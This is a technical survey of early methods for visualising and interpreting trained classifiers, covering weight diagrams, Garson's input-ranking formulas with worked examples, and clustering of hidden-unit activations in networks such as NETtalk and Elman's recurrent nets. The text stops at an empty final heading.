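# Early visual methods for reading neural networks, support vector machines and tree ensembles

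## The models, and what there is to draw

Early visual methods for reading classifiers draw a trained prediction program so that a person can see what it has learned. Statisticians, medical informaticians and visualisation researchers devised them, mostly between the late 1980s and about 2010. They worked on neural networks, support vector machines and large collections of decision trees, which predicted well but which almost nobody could read. Rao and Potts (1997), in *Visualizing Bagged Decision Trees*, mapped the areas in which a collection of trees predicts each class. Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005) turned support vector machines into nomograms, charts on which a reader adds up points to get a probability. Tzeng and Ma (2005), in *Opening the Black Box*, drew neural networks with sizes and colours that depend on the data passing through them.

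A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a few classes, such as spam or not spam. The items in the description, such as a patient's age or how often a word occurs in an email, are its inputs. A learning algorithm finds the rule for choosing a class from a training set, which is a list of past cases with the right class attached. The analyst then counts the classifier's errors on a test set that was not used in training. With two inputs, every possible case is a point on a sheet of paper, and the classifier divides the sheet into decision regions, one for each class. The edge between them is the decision boundary. With thirty inputs, the regions and the boundary are in thirty dimensions, which makes them hard to draw.

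### Decision trees and bagging

A decision tree classifies a case by testing one input at a time. One fork might test whether blood pressure is above 140, the next whether the patient smokes. Each result sends the case left or right until it reaches a leaf, which assigns a class. The tests divide the input space into rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. Hardly any model is easier to explain. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) once used an overhead projector to show the judges of Colorado a large tree about delays in criminal trials. At one fork, the tree separated out District N as slow, and as Breiman left he overheard a judge telling a colleague that this was no surprise.

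Trees are also unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3% of the training cases could produce quite a different tree with nearly the same test error. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", makes use of this instability. The method, which Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors* (1996), draws n cases at random with replacement from a training set of n, so that some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It grows a tree on that sample, repeats the process (50 times in his classification experiments), runs each new case down all the trees, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. On a task of recognising capital letters, the error fell from 12.6% for a single tree to 6.4% for the bagged trees. On diabetes data it fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%, which Breiman suspected was close to the lowest error attainable there. A random forest adds more randomness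 by choosing the input for each fork from only a few picked at random.

### Neural networks

The standard network of the period has three layers. Inputs I₁ to Iₘ feed a row of hidden units H₁ to Hₙ, and the hidden units feed the output. Every connection carries a number, its weight. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function s that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

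Hⱼ = s(W₁ⱼI₁ + W₂ⱼI₂ + … + WₘⱼIₘ), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The output unit does the same with the hidden units' outputs: O = s(V₁H₁ + V₂H₂ + … + VₙHₙ). The sigmoid turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, a sum of 2 into 0.88 and a sum of −2 into 0.12. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given case. Many networks also add a constant to each sum, called the unit's bias or threshold.

Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the error on the training set. The network needs the sigmoid because without it the two layers would collapse into one weighted sum, and the decision boundary would always be flat. The sigmoid lets the boundary bend, but its shape then depends on a great many weights that mean little individually. Tzeng and Ma built a spam filter with 8,200 weights just between its 82 inputs and 100 hidden units.

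### Support vector machines

A support vector machine begins with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Many hyperplanes may separate the two classes in the training set. The algorithm picks the one farthest from the nearest cases on either side, which are called the support vectors.

Real classes seldom separate so neatly. The remedy is to add products of the inputs as further inputs, because a boundary that is flat in the enlarged space can be curved in the original one. This gets large quickly. As Breiman worked out, 30 inputs turn into about 40,000 if one includes all products up to the fourth degree. A kernel avoids the bookkeeping. It is a function K that measures how similar two cases are, and with a suitable choice of K the algorithm gets the curved boundary without ever writing the products out. The finished machine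 computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

where x is the new case, the xᵢ are the support vectors, yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of xᵢ, and training fixes the positive weights αᵢ and the constant b. The sign of f(x) gives the class, and its size grows with the distance from the boundary. Suppose there are two support vectors, each with weight 2, and b is 0. If the new case has similarity 0.9 to the positive one and 0.3 to the negative one, then f(x) = 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the prediction is positive. What a reader finds inside such a machine is a list of old cases with weights attached. No part of the formula belongs to blood pressure or to age.

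### Log odds and additive models

Several of the pictures use a log odds scale for probabilities. The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a probability of 0.8 has log odds of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, and a probability of 0.2 has log odds of about −1.39. The sigmoid, the same function as in the network, converts log odds back to a probability.

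This scale is useful because pieces of evidence can be added together on it. In *Nomograms for Visualization of Naive Bayesian Classifier*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues worked an example with the passengers and crew of the Titanic. Their model, naive Bayes, treats the inputs as independent of each other within each class. Everyone starts at −0.74, because 711 of the 2,201 people on board survived. Being female adds 1.74 and travelling first class adds 1.25. The total for a female first-class passenger is −0.74 + 1.74 + 1.25 = 2.25, or a probability of survival of about 0.90.

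A model is additive if its score is a sum of terms that each depend on one input. An input's effect function is the curve or list that shows how much each of its values contributes to the score. Logistic regression, which is widely used in medical statistics, is additive because its log odds are a constant plus the sum of each input times its coefficient. A support vector machine with a linear kernel is also additive.

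Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Wejchert and Tesauro, in *Neural Network Visualization*, trained small networks on two toy problems whose inputs were rows of zeros and ones. For "majority", the right output is 1 if more than half of the inputs are 1. Each input counts the same whatever the others are, and a network with no hidden units can solve the problem. For "symmetry", the output indicates whether the row is its own mirror image. A 1 at the left end is evidence for symmetry if the right end is also 1 and rules it out if the right end is 0. No sum of one-input terms can express that, so the network needs hidden units.

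How fully a model can be drawn on paper depends largely on whether its inputs interact. A chart with one scale per input can show everything an additive model computes, however many inputs there are. The same chart generally leaves something out for a tree with several forks, a network with hidden units or a support vector machine with a curved boundary.

### Accuracy without reasons

In this literature, a black box is a model whose predictions anyone can obtain but whose way of reaching them is hard to understand. People objected to black boxes partly on legal grounds. In *Data Mining and Visualization*, Kohavi (2000) imagined a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, that predicts loan defaults better than a loan officer does. He wrote that the bank still could not reject an applicant for being on the wrong side of a 37-dimensional hyperplane, because the law required the officer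 to explain the refusal. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, also listed legality among the problems with systems that their makers do not understand.

The perceptron is an odd example of an unreadable model, though, because its score is a weighted sum, so the officer could in principle list what each of the 37 inputs contributed. Kohavi himself ranks short lists of if-then rules as the most readable, followed by trees, then linear models, which are only a little harder to read, and finally neural networks. He also saw that research had drifted towards unreadable models because a test set gives an objective measure of accuracy, and there is no such measure for insight.

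Support vector machines often predicted better than logistic regression, but according to Cho, Yu and colleagues (2008), in *Application of irregular and unbalanced data to predict diabetic nephropathy*, physicians kept using logistic regression because it gives an odds ratio for every input. An effect function shows how the prediction would change if one of the patient's values changed, which, they added, a physician may want to know.

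Rao and Potts began their paper by noting that bagging turns the instability of trees into accuracy but destroys the simple interpretation that made people like trees. Theorists were then trying to explain the gain in accuracy by splitting the prediction error algebraically into bias and variance. Rao and Potts proposed looking at the decision boundary instead. Tzeng and Ma were concerned that a network stores what it has learned as weights and connections, which don't directly show how inputs relate to outputs, whereas scientists and engineers want functions they can understand and validate. People also chose the number of hidden units and other settings by trial and error, and Tzeng and Ma thought a good picture might reduce the need for this.

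Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised going for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards. The visual methods are attempts at that second step. The main alternative to drawing was rule extraction, which restates what a trained network does as a list of readable rules and goes back to Stephen Gallant's work of 1988.

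### Parameters, output and response to data

A drawing of a trained model can show the model's internal numbers, its predictions across the input space, or its response to particular cases.

An obvious way to start reading a network is to look at its parameters. In *Visualizing Learning and Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1992) argued that networks are hard to understand because they have so many real-valued parameters, and that seeing these as pictures would help. Hinton diagrams draw each weight as a box, and bond diagrams draw it as a triangle pointing along its connection. In 1991 David Garson ranked the inputs by multiplying weights along the paths from input to output. All of these methods depend on weights that can differ from one training run to the next. Breiman trained one small network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, changing only the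 random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Each gave a different picture. A drawing of the weights therefore accurately shows one trained network but is weaker evidence about the data used to train it.

Drawing a model's output requires no access to its inside. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann call this showing the model in the data space. For a classifier, one samples many points from the input space, has the model classify each one, and colours the points by class. This works for any black box, but the number of inputs limits it. A grid with 100 steps along each axis has 10,000 points for two inputs and 10²⁰ for ten. Most of those points would also lie far from any real case. Kohavi gives the example of 100,000 points scattered evenly through a ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, where the point nearest the centre is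 typically 0.55 away from it.

*Open-Box Training of Kernel Support Vector Machines* (Khatami and Schultz, 2019) describes how Caragea and colleagues used tours, which are animated sequences of two-dimensional projections, to see which inputs a support vector machine relied on. Other analysts varied one input at a time. A partial dependence plot averages the resulting predictions over the data set, while individual conditional expectation curves show a separate line for each case.

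The remaining option is to choose some data and record what the model does with them. WPI's *Preliminary Research*, a project report on network visualisation, objected to bond diagrams because they cannot display the activations for a specific case, and without one it is hard to tell how a network solves a problem or why it fails. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, had already examined how the hidden units of their network NETtalk respond to different letters and sounds. Włodzisław Duch plotted hidden activations as points in 2004, and *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016) applied newer projection techniques to much larger networks. The counterpart for forests is the proximity plot, which places two cases close together if they often land in the same leaf. These pictures show how a model handles the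 data that matter, but they hold only for the chosen cases.

| What the picture shows | Method | Model | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Hinton diagram | Neural network | 1986 |
| Parameters | Bond diagram (Wejchert and Tesauro) | Neural network | 1989 |
| Parameters | Garson's ranking of inputs | Neural network | 1991 |
| Output | Hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots (in the survey by Craven and Shavlik) | Units of a neural network | By 1992 |
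| Output | Maps of decision regions (Rao and Potts) | Bagged trees | 1997 |
| Output | Projection tours | Support vector machine | 2001 |
| Output | Partial dependence plot | Any | 2001 |
| Output | Nomogram (Možina and colleagues) | Naive Bayes | 2004 |
| Output | Nomogram (Jakulin and colleagues) | Support vector machine | 2005 |
| Output | Individual conditional expectation curves | Any | 2015 |
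| Response to data | Analysis of hidden units (Sejnowski and Rosenberg) | Neural network | 1987 |
| Response to data | Proximity plot | Random forest | Early 2000s |
| Response to data | Duch's plots of hidden activations | Neural network | 2004 |
| Response to data | Data-driven visualisation (Tzeng and Ma) | Neural network | 2005 |
| Response to data | Projections of learned representations | Deep neural network | 2016 |

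Some of these placements are debatable. A nomogram of a logistic regression draws the model's coefficients, so it could be listed under parameters. It is listed under output because an additive model's effect functions and constant determine the prediction for every possible case, which a reader can work out with a ruler. Partial dependence plots need a data set to average over, but they are also under output because the height of the curve is an average prediction.

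## Drawing a network's weights and ranking its inputs

A network with two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output is enough to show how drawings of weights work and where they mislead. Input 1 feeds A with weight 4 and B with weight 1. Input 2 feeds A with weight 1 and B with weight 2. A feeds the output with weight 0.1, and B feeds it with weight 3. For now, the units have no biases.

### Hinton diagrams and bond diagrams

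A Hinton diagram gives each unit its own panel, with a box for every weight into or out of that unit. White boxes stand for positive weights and black boxes for negative ones, and the area of a box is proportional to the size of the weight. Craven and Shavlik illustrated the method with a network of this same shape. In a hidden unit's panel, the bottom row holds the weights from the inputs and a higher row holds the weight to the output. A's panel would have a large white box beside a small one, with a tiny box above them. B's would have a small box beside a medium one, with a large box above them. The reader can see that A responds mainly to input 1 and B more to input 2.

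The WPI report found two faults in this display. The panels are separate, so they don't show how the units are connected, and it is hard to work out how the units act together. People also judge areas less accurately than lengths. The box for A's weight of 4 is only about six times as wide as the box for its weight of 0.1, although the weight is forty times as large.

Wejchert and Tesauro designed the bond diagram to show a network's weights together with its wiring. Each unit is a circle whose area is proportional to its threshold. Triangles start at the circle and point towards the units it connects to. Their length shows the size of the weight and their colour shows its sign, red for positive and blue for negative. In the network that had learned the majority problem, all the triangles were positive and about equally long, and the output's circle was large. Every input therefore counts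 equally, and the threshold sets how many must be on to activate the output. With five inputs of weight 1, for example, a threshold of 2.5 would work.

The diagram for the symmetry problem is harder to read. The network had six inputs, two hidden units and one output. The outermost mirror pair of inputs had the longest triangles, and the other two pairs had successively shorter ones. Which pair had the longest depended on the random starting weights. To see why such a ranking works, suppose the weights into one hidden unit are 4, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −4. A row that is its own mirror image sums to 0, because each pair cancels. Any other row has a nonzero sum, because 4, 2 and 1 cannot cancel one another. That sum may be positive or negative, so a second hidden unit with the opposite weights is needed to detect the other sign. The row is symmetric if neither unit is strongly active. In some of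 their successful runs, Wejchert and Tesauro found that the two hidden units had opposite weights.

They also watched the triangles grow during training. The signs of the weights into the hidden units settled early, and their relative sizes settled later. In the runs that failed, one of the two hidden units had usually acquired wrong signs near the start, and the learning algorithm could not correct them. To follow these changes, they drew each hidden unit's weights as a single moving point, with each weight pulling the point along its own spoke. Different sets of weights can land on the same point, so the plot is better for comparing runs than for reading off a solution.

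The symmetry network has 14 weights. Wejchert and Tesauro's workstation was fast enough for the software to keep up with training only to about 30 weights, and they left networks with thousands of units to other techniques. Long triangles take up a lot of room, and it is hard to compare a bias drawn as the area of a circle with a weight drawn as the length of a triangle. Among the commercial programs in the WPI survey, QwikNet avoided the comparison problem by drawing each bias as another weighted line, but this added more lines to the diagram. EasyNN showed weights by line thickness, but lines that are too thick hide one another. Tzeng and Ma considered both Hinton and bond diagrams impractical for large networks.

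### Hyperplane diagrams and response-function plots

Craven and Shavlik's survey covers two other kinds of drawing that show what a unit does with its weights. *Introduction*, a project chapter from WPI, describes both as attempts to display how each unit partitions its input space.

A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 where its weighted sum, including the bias, is 0. With two inputs, those points form a straight line. If A has a bias of −2.5 and B a bias of −1.5, A's line is 4I₁ + I₂ = 2.5, which crosses the unit square steeply from (0.625, 0) to (0.375, 1) because A depends mostly on input 1. B's line is I₁ + 2I₂ = 1.5, which slopes more gently from (0, 0.75) to (1, 0.25). A hyperplane diagram draws such a line for every hidden unit. Adding the training cases as dots shows which unit separates which cases.

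The line does not show how sharply a unit switches. Multiplying A's weights and bias by ten leaves the line in place but raises the activation at the point (0.7, 0) from 0.57 to 0.95. A response-function plot shows this difference by shading every point according to the unit's activation. The same plot for the output unit has a curved edge, and for a classifier it is effectively a map of the decision regions.

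The number of inputs limits both drawings more than the number of units does. Two inputs fit on paper, and three fit in a perspective drawing. Beyond that, the analyst has to pick two inputs and hold the rest fixed. With 13 inputs there are 78 possible pairs, and each picture changes with the values chosen for the other eleven. Even with only two inputs, a few dozen lines on one square would also be hard to read.

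### NVIS

*NVIS* (Streeter, Ward and Alvarez, 2001) presented an interactive tool, which Matt Streeter had developed in the WPI project, that was meant to overcome some of these limits. A white circle inside each unit grows with the unit's activation for the current case. Each weight is drawn as a line segment, cyan if positive and red if negative, whose length shows the weight's size. The tool can also show the weights as a compact matrix. A user can drag a weight to a new value and watch the network's error change. If training is still running, the weight sometimes snaps back, and sometimes all the other weights change as the network moves toward a different solution.

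Streeter's best example of learning something from a drawing, in the project's *Results* chapter, uses a network that predicted house values around Boston from 13 inputs, through hidden layers of four and two units. All the weights from the crime rate were negative, and all those from the number of rooms were positive. The weights from the property tax rate and the share of old houses were weaker than those from the ratio of pupils to teachers, so Streeter judged those two inputs less important. People already knew that crime lowers house prices, as Streeter more or less acknowledges, but the same reading could be tried on problems where they don't know the answer.

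The drawing of the housing network worked because, by luck, all the weights in the later layers were positive except one small one, so the sign of a weight leaving an input was also the direction of its effect on the price. Streeter found other networks harder to analyse, such as one that predicted the performance of computer processors. Not counting biases, that network has 22 weights and the housing network has 62, so the number of weights is only a rough guide to when these pictures fail.

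Network size also limits how readable these drawings are. Streeter's prototype drew networks in a circle with every unit connected to every other. Trying it with 15, 30 and 60 units exposed the problem, as the number of connected pairs rose from 105 to 435 to 1,770. The largest network in the *Results* chapter, which sorted images into seven classes, had 260 weights, and that chapter contains no interpretation of it. Tzeng and Ma granted that NVIS could handle larger networks than its predecessors but thought the drawing became too complex once there were many weights. Marcus Beck wrote a similar plotting function that used line thickness for a weight's size and black or grey for its sign. In *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on his blog, R is my friend, he called such diagrams "quite useless for anything but the simplest models".

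A drawing can also be wrong, as Streeter found when a bug in the program made some nonzero weights look like zero. He was training a network to tell whether a four-digit binary number has an odd number of 1s, and two of the five weights into the output appeared as zero. He removed the two hidden units that seemed idle, and the network learned faster. It learned faster again when he removed a third. He then discovered the bug. The speed-up had been a coincidence, and after fixing the bug he got no decisive results from pruning networks this way. Streeter (2000), in *Conclusions*, still listed help with a network's layout among the tool's uses, but qualified it with "potentially".

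Craven and Shavlik tried a different way to make hidden units easier to read, using knowledge-based networks, in which roughly correct rules set the connections and starting weights before training. A drawing of such a network is easier to read because the reader can relate it to the rules.

### When a thick link hardly matters

In the small network, the thickest link in the first layer runs from input 1 to A. The first-layer weights add up to 5 for input 1 and 3 for input 2. Anyone ranking the inputs from the first layer alone would put input 1 first.

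But A's activation can only lie between 0 and 1, and A feeds the output with weight 0.1, so input 1 can move the output's sum by at most 0.1 through A. B can move it by up to 3. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.825. Raising only input 1 to 1 takes the output to 0.908, while raising only input 2 to 1 takes it to 0.938, so input 2 matters more. Tzeng and Ma criticized NVIS for this reason, because it draws the weights directly and a small weight in the next layer can cancel the influence of a large one.

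Weights depend on the scale of the inputs, because an input with smaller values needs larger weights to have the same influence. If a distance is recorded in kilometres instead of metres, its weights must be a thousand times larger to give the same predictions.

### Garson's method in two forms

Garson's 1991 remedy was to follow each path from an input to the output and take both weights along it into account. Two versions of the calculation are in use, and they give different answers about which input matters more in the small network.

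Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give the version that keeps the output weight. Write Wᵢⱼ for the weight from input i to hidden unit j and Vⱼ for the weight from that unit to the output. The score of input i is

Sᵢ = Σⱼ |Vⱼ| × |Wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Wₖⱼ|

The method divides each hidden unit's importance, |Vⱼ|, among the inputs in proportion to their weights. An input's score is the sum of its portions from all the hidden units, and its share is that score divided by the total of all the scores. Unit A's importance is 0.1, of which four fifths (0.08) goes to input 1 and one fifth (0.02) to input 2. Unit B's importance is 3, of which a third (1) goes to input 1 and two thirds (2) to input 2. The scores are 1.08 and 2.02, so the shares are about 35% and 65%.

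Tzeng and Ma print a version that looks as if it does the same. It first multiplies the two weights on each path and then divides by the sum of such products for the hidden unit:

rᵢⱼ = |WᵢⱼVⱼ| / Σₖ |WₖⱼVⱼ|

Every term in the lower sum contains the same factor |Vⱼ|, so it can come outside the sum, where it cancels with the one on top:

rᵢⱼ = |Vⱼ||Wᵢⱼ| / (|Vⱼ| Σₖ |Wₖⱼ|) = |Wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |Wₖⱼ|

The output weight drops out, so each hidden unit adds a total of 1 to the input scores, however little it contributes to the output. Input 1 gets 0.8 from A and 0.33 from B, and input 2 gets 0.2 and 0.67. The scores are 1.13 and 0.87, or about 57% and 43%, so input 1 ranks first. Tzeng and Ma explain clearly why the second layer matters, but it drops out of the formula they print, which is the mistake the method was supposed to prevent.

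| Way of ranking | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights only | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Garson, output weight kept (Mak and Blanning) | 35% | 65% |
| Garson, output weight divides out (Tzeng and Ma) | 57% | 43% |
| Change in the output's sum when the input goes from 0 to 1 | 39% | 61% |

The original was probably the version that keeps the output weight. Mak and Blanning cite Garson's article directly and remark that his measure emphasizes the weights into the output more than a rival measure does, which could not be true of a formula that ignores them. It would also be odd to multiply by a weight only to divide by it again. The documentation of NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistics language R, describes the algorithm in *Variable importance using connection weights* as Garson's, "modified by Goh 1995". The second version may have come from that modification, although the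 documentation doesn't describe it. The version without the output weight has lasted, and the Python code on a teaching page, *1. Concepts & Definitions*, computes it under Garson's name.

Anyone using a program that reports Garson shares can check it with the four input weights and two output weights above. If the program returns 57% and 43%, the output weights have no effect on its ranking.

### Lost signs

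Both versions use absolute values, so a share doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. In a model of house prices, crime and the number of rooms would both get positive shares.

Signs also affect the size of the share. If A's output weight changes from 0.1 to −0.75, input 1 pushes the output down through A (4 × (−0.75) = −3) and up through B (1 × 3 = 3), and the two products cancel. Garson's method, with the output weight kept, adds up their absolute contributions and gives input 1 a share of 43%.

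Something like this seems to have happened in Mak and Blanning's example. They trained a network with three hidden units on the judgements of 36 senior MBA students about whether a firm should launch a new product. A firm's financial strength counted against a launch through one hidden unit and in favour of it through another. Garson's measure ranked financial strength second among the seven inputs. Two measures that keep the signs, one by Yoon and colleagues and one by Mak and Blanning, ranked the cost of developing the market second. Mak and Blanning attributed the difference to how Garson's measure normalises its terms, but the opposite signs explain it at least as well. All three measures ranked the firm's market position first, whereas logistic regression and two other standard methods ranked expected growth in demand first. Nobody knew the correct ranking, so the example can't show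 which method was best.

In a small diagram, a reader can trace the signs of the weights by eye. Raising an input raises the output through a hidden unit if the two weights along the path have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* adds a rule that two inputs interact if their weights into the same hidden unit have opposite signs. A network that Streeter designed by hand fits this rule. It compares two numbers by giving one a large positive weight and the other a negative weight of equal size, so the hidden unit is near 1 when the first number is larger and near 0 when it is smaller. But the rule misses many interactions. The two inputs to A interact even though both their weights are positive. Raising input 2 from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to A's activation when input 1 is 0, but only 0.01 when input 1 is 1,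 because A is already close to its maximum.

### Testing the rankings

A share can also arise by chance, so Julian Olden and Donald Jackson proposed a randomisation test in 2002. The analyst trains the network and records Garson's shares and the products of the weights along its paths. The analyst then shuffles the outcomes among the training cases, which destroys any real relation between inputs and outcome, and retrains the network from the same starting weights. Repeating this many times shows which values arise by chance. A value from the real data counts as significant if it is more extreme than nearly all of these. The analyst can then draw only the connections that pass the test, which is a better way to simplify the diagram than leaving out lines because they look thin.

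The test cannot correct for a bad measure of importance, and finding out which measures are bad requires data for which the true ranking is known. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used real ecological data. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) argued that this could not establish accuracy. They generated artificial data with known numerical relationships between inputs and outcome, trained networks on it, and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The connection-weight method performed best. It multiplies the raw weights along each path, including their signs, and adds up the products. In the original small network it gives 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 3 = 3.4 for input 1 and 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 3 = 6.1 for input 2. Its average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92, against 0.28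 to 0.74 for the other methods, and it was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, performed worst.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most of the earlier comparisons shared certain methodological faults. He ran a simulation designed to avoid them and, contrary to the earlier result, found Garson's method preferable to connection weights in every sample.

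Two things could help to explain the conflict. First, the tests may have used different versions of "Garson's algorithm", and the version without the output weight has an obvious handicap. Second, the results may depend on the kind of relationship in the data. Adding up signed products suits an input that pushes the outcome mostly in one direction, but it can fail badly on a problem like symmetry. If the two hidden units have opposite input weights and feed the output equally, the products for every input add up to zero, so the method rates all six inputs as unimportant even though the network needs every one. For the weights 4, 2 and 1, Garson's shares would be 29%, 14% and 7% for each input in the three pairs, which is much nearer the truth.

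On the blog R is my friend, Beck changed Garson's method to keep the sign and tested it on an easy case. He trained a network with eight inputs on 10,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. He plotted the results beside the true coefficients, and the two looked similar. He suggested repeating the test with interactions and squared terms, where a network would have an advantage over ordinary regression.

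Neither Garson's shares nor connection weights take biases into account. Giving B a bias of 10 in the original network keeps its activation above 0.9999 for any inputs between 0 and 1, so B is practically constant and only A still responds to the inputs. Input 1 then has about twice the effect of input 2. But Garson's method, with the output weight kept, still gives 35% and 65%, and the connection weights are still 3.4 and 6.1.

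Mak and Blanning corrected for this by multiplying each path by the slope of the hidden unit's sigmoid, which is z(1 − z) for an activation z. The slope is 0.25 when the activation is 0.5 and almost 0 when it is near 0 or 1. Since the slope differs from case to case, they averaged it over the training set, so their measure depends on the data as well as the weights.

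## Mapping what the hidden units do

Mak and Blanning's correction requires the activation of every hidden unit for every training case. An analyst can also examine these activations directly. The analyst freezes the weights of the trained network, passes a data set through it and records each hidden unit's output for each case. With 80 hidden units, each case becomes a list of 80 numbers, or a point in 80-dimensional space. The analyst then either clusters the points into groups of near neighbours or projects them onto a plane and colours them by class.

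### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the smallest problem for which mapping the hidden units is useful. The correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. When the inputs are plotted as the two axes of a square, each class occupies two opposite corners. No straight line separates the classes, so a network needs hidden units to solve the problem. It could have two hidden units with very steep sigmoids, where one switches on if at least one input is 1 (OR) and the other switches on only if both are 1 (AND).

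| Input 1 | Input 2 | OR unit | AND unit | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Plotted by their hidden activations, the four inputs fall on only three points: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The two inputs that need the output 1 now share the point (1, 0), and the line OR − AND = 0.5 separates it from the other two points. *Learning Internal Representations*, a book chapter from 1986, shows that the network can do without hidden units if it is given a third input that is 1 whenever the first two are both 1, since that input does the job of the AND unit.

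The output unit can form only a flat boundary, so the clusters must be tight and also lie on the correct sides of that boundary. If the hidden units merely copied the inputs, the map would have four neat points, but the output unit would still fail because no flat boundary could separate them correctly.

With two or three hidden units, one can plot the points directly, giving each unit its own axis. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) sets the limit at three because people are bad at reading data in four or more dimensions. Almost every network of practical interest has more than three hidden units.

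### Clusters of sounds and words

NETtalk read English text through a window seven letters wide and produced the sound of the middle letter. The version that Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed had 80 hidden units and got 95% right on the 1,000 common words used for training. About a fifth of the units were highly active for any given letter. One responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities, so examining them one by one explained little.

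Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore averaged the activations for each pairing of a letter with a sound, which gave 79 points in 80 dimensions. They grouped these by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups until all the points are in one tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Within the vowels, the next division was mostly by letter, whereas the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. They repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees had the same main branches, which gives the method an advantage over weight diagrams.

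It is less clear how much of the tree's structure originated in the network. A follow-up, *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, found that the vowels were arranged by tongue height and place of articulation, although nobody had built these features into the code for the sounds. The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. The analysis led to the discovery that much of this arrangement is already present in the simple correspondences between English vowel sounds and their spellings. So the clustering revealed something about English that the network may have needed to do little more than reproduce.

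The same question arises for the sonar network that Gorman and Sejnowski described in 1988, which distinguished the echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock. They related features of the echoes to the weights into the network's hidden units. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the class of the most similar old one, has no hidden units but got 82.7% right on the same data. Echoes of the same class were evidently already similar, so a map of hidden activations would probably show some of that grouping whatever the network had learned.

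Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, removed this kind of similarity from the inputs. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and gave each word its own input unit, so that no word resembled any other. He trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word from the current word and a copy of its own previous hidden activations, which served as a memory of the sentence so far. Elman then averaged the hidden activations for each word across all its occurrences and clustered the 29 averages. The clusters separated verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. They also divided verbs by whether they needed an object.

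Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging each word's hidden activations was dangerous. The activations depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words, so their averages would resemble each other "even without learning". Plate suggested clustering the individual occurrences as a check, and Elman did so with all 27,000 or so. The tree was too big to print, but no occurrence of any word fell in another word's branch.

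That check is weaker than it looks, because every word has its own input unit and even random weights would tend to keep the occurrences of one word together. Clustering the activations of an untrained copy of the network would have been a better control for explaining why nouns group with nouns. Elman's other experiment also leaves that question open. He replaced "man" with "zog", a word the network had not been trained on, and with no further training "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman reasonably interpreted this as the network using context to predict a certain kind of word. But the same result would follow from Plate's explanation, since the network had no information about "zog" except what came before it.

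### Trajectories through a sentence

A tree shows which states are similar but not the order in which the network passes through them. In *Distributed Representations* (1991), Elman trained a similar network on sentences with relative clauses and drew its path through hidden space word by word. Wejchert and Tesauro had drawn trajectories before, but theirs followed a unit's weights during training, while Elman's followed activations with the weights fixed.

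This network had 70 hidden units, so Elman used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component is a weighted sum of all the units, so it can pick up a distinction that no single unit represents.

Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The clause in the middle is identical, but the network has to retain whether the subject was singular to predict the correct main verb form. Along the second component, the two paths stayed apart through the whole clause and converged at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. The plane of components 1 and 3 separated verbs that forbid, allow or require an object. On components 1 and 11, a relative clause traced roughly the same shape as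 the main clause but shifted to one side, and a clause nested inside it shifted further. After about three levels, both the pattern and the network's level-dependent predictions degraded.

Unlike the tree, these pictures suggest a mechanism, but they depend heavily on which components are plotted. Seventy components make 2,415 possible pairs, and someone who looks through enough of them will find a tidy picture. Elman reported that the embedding pattern held for all sentences with the same grammatical form, which makes a lucky find less likely. A direct test would be to shift the activations along the second component in mid-sentence and see whether the predicted verb changes from singular to plural.

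The map may also show distinctions that have no effect on the output. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1988), Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland clustered the hidden activations of a network trained on strings from an artificial grammar and found that the activations reflected the entire path taken through the grammar. Elman noted that the networks retained information about how they had reached a state even when the task did not require it.

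### Corners of a hypercube

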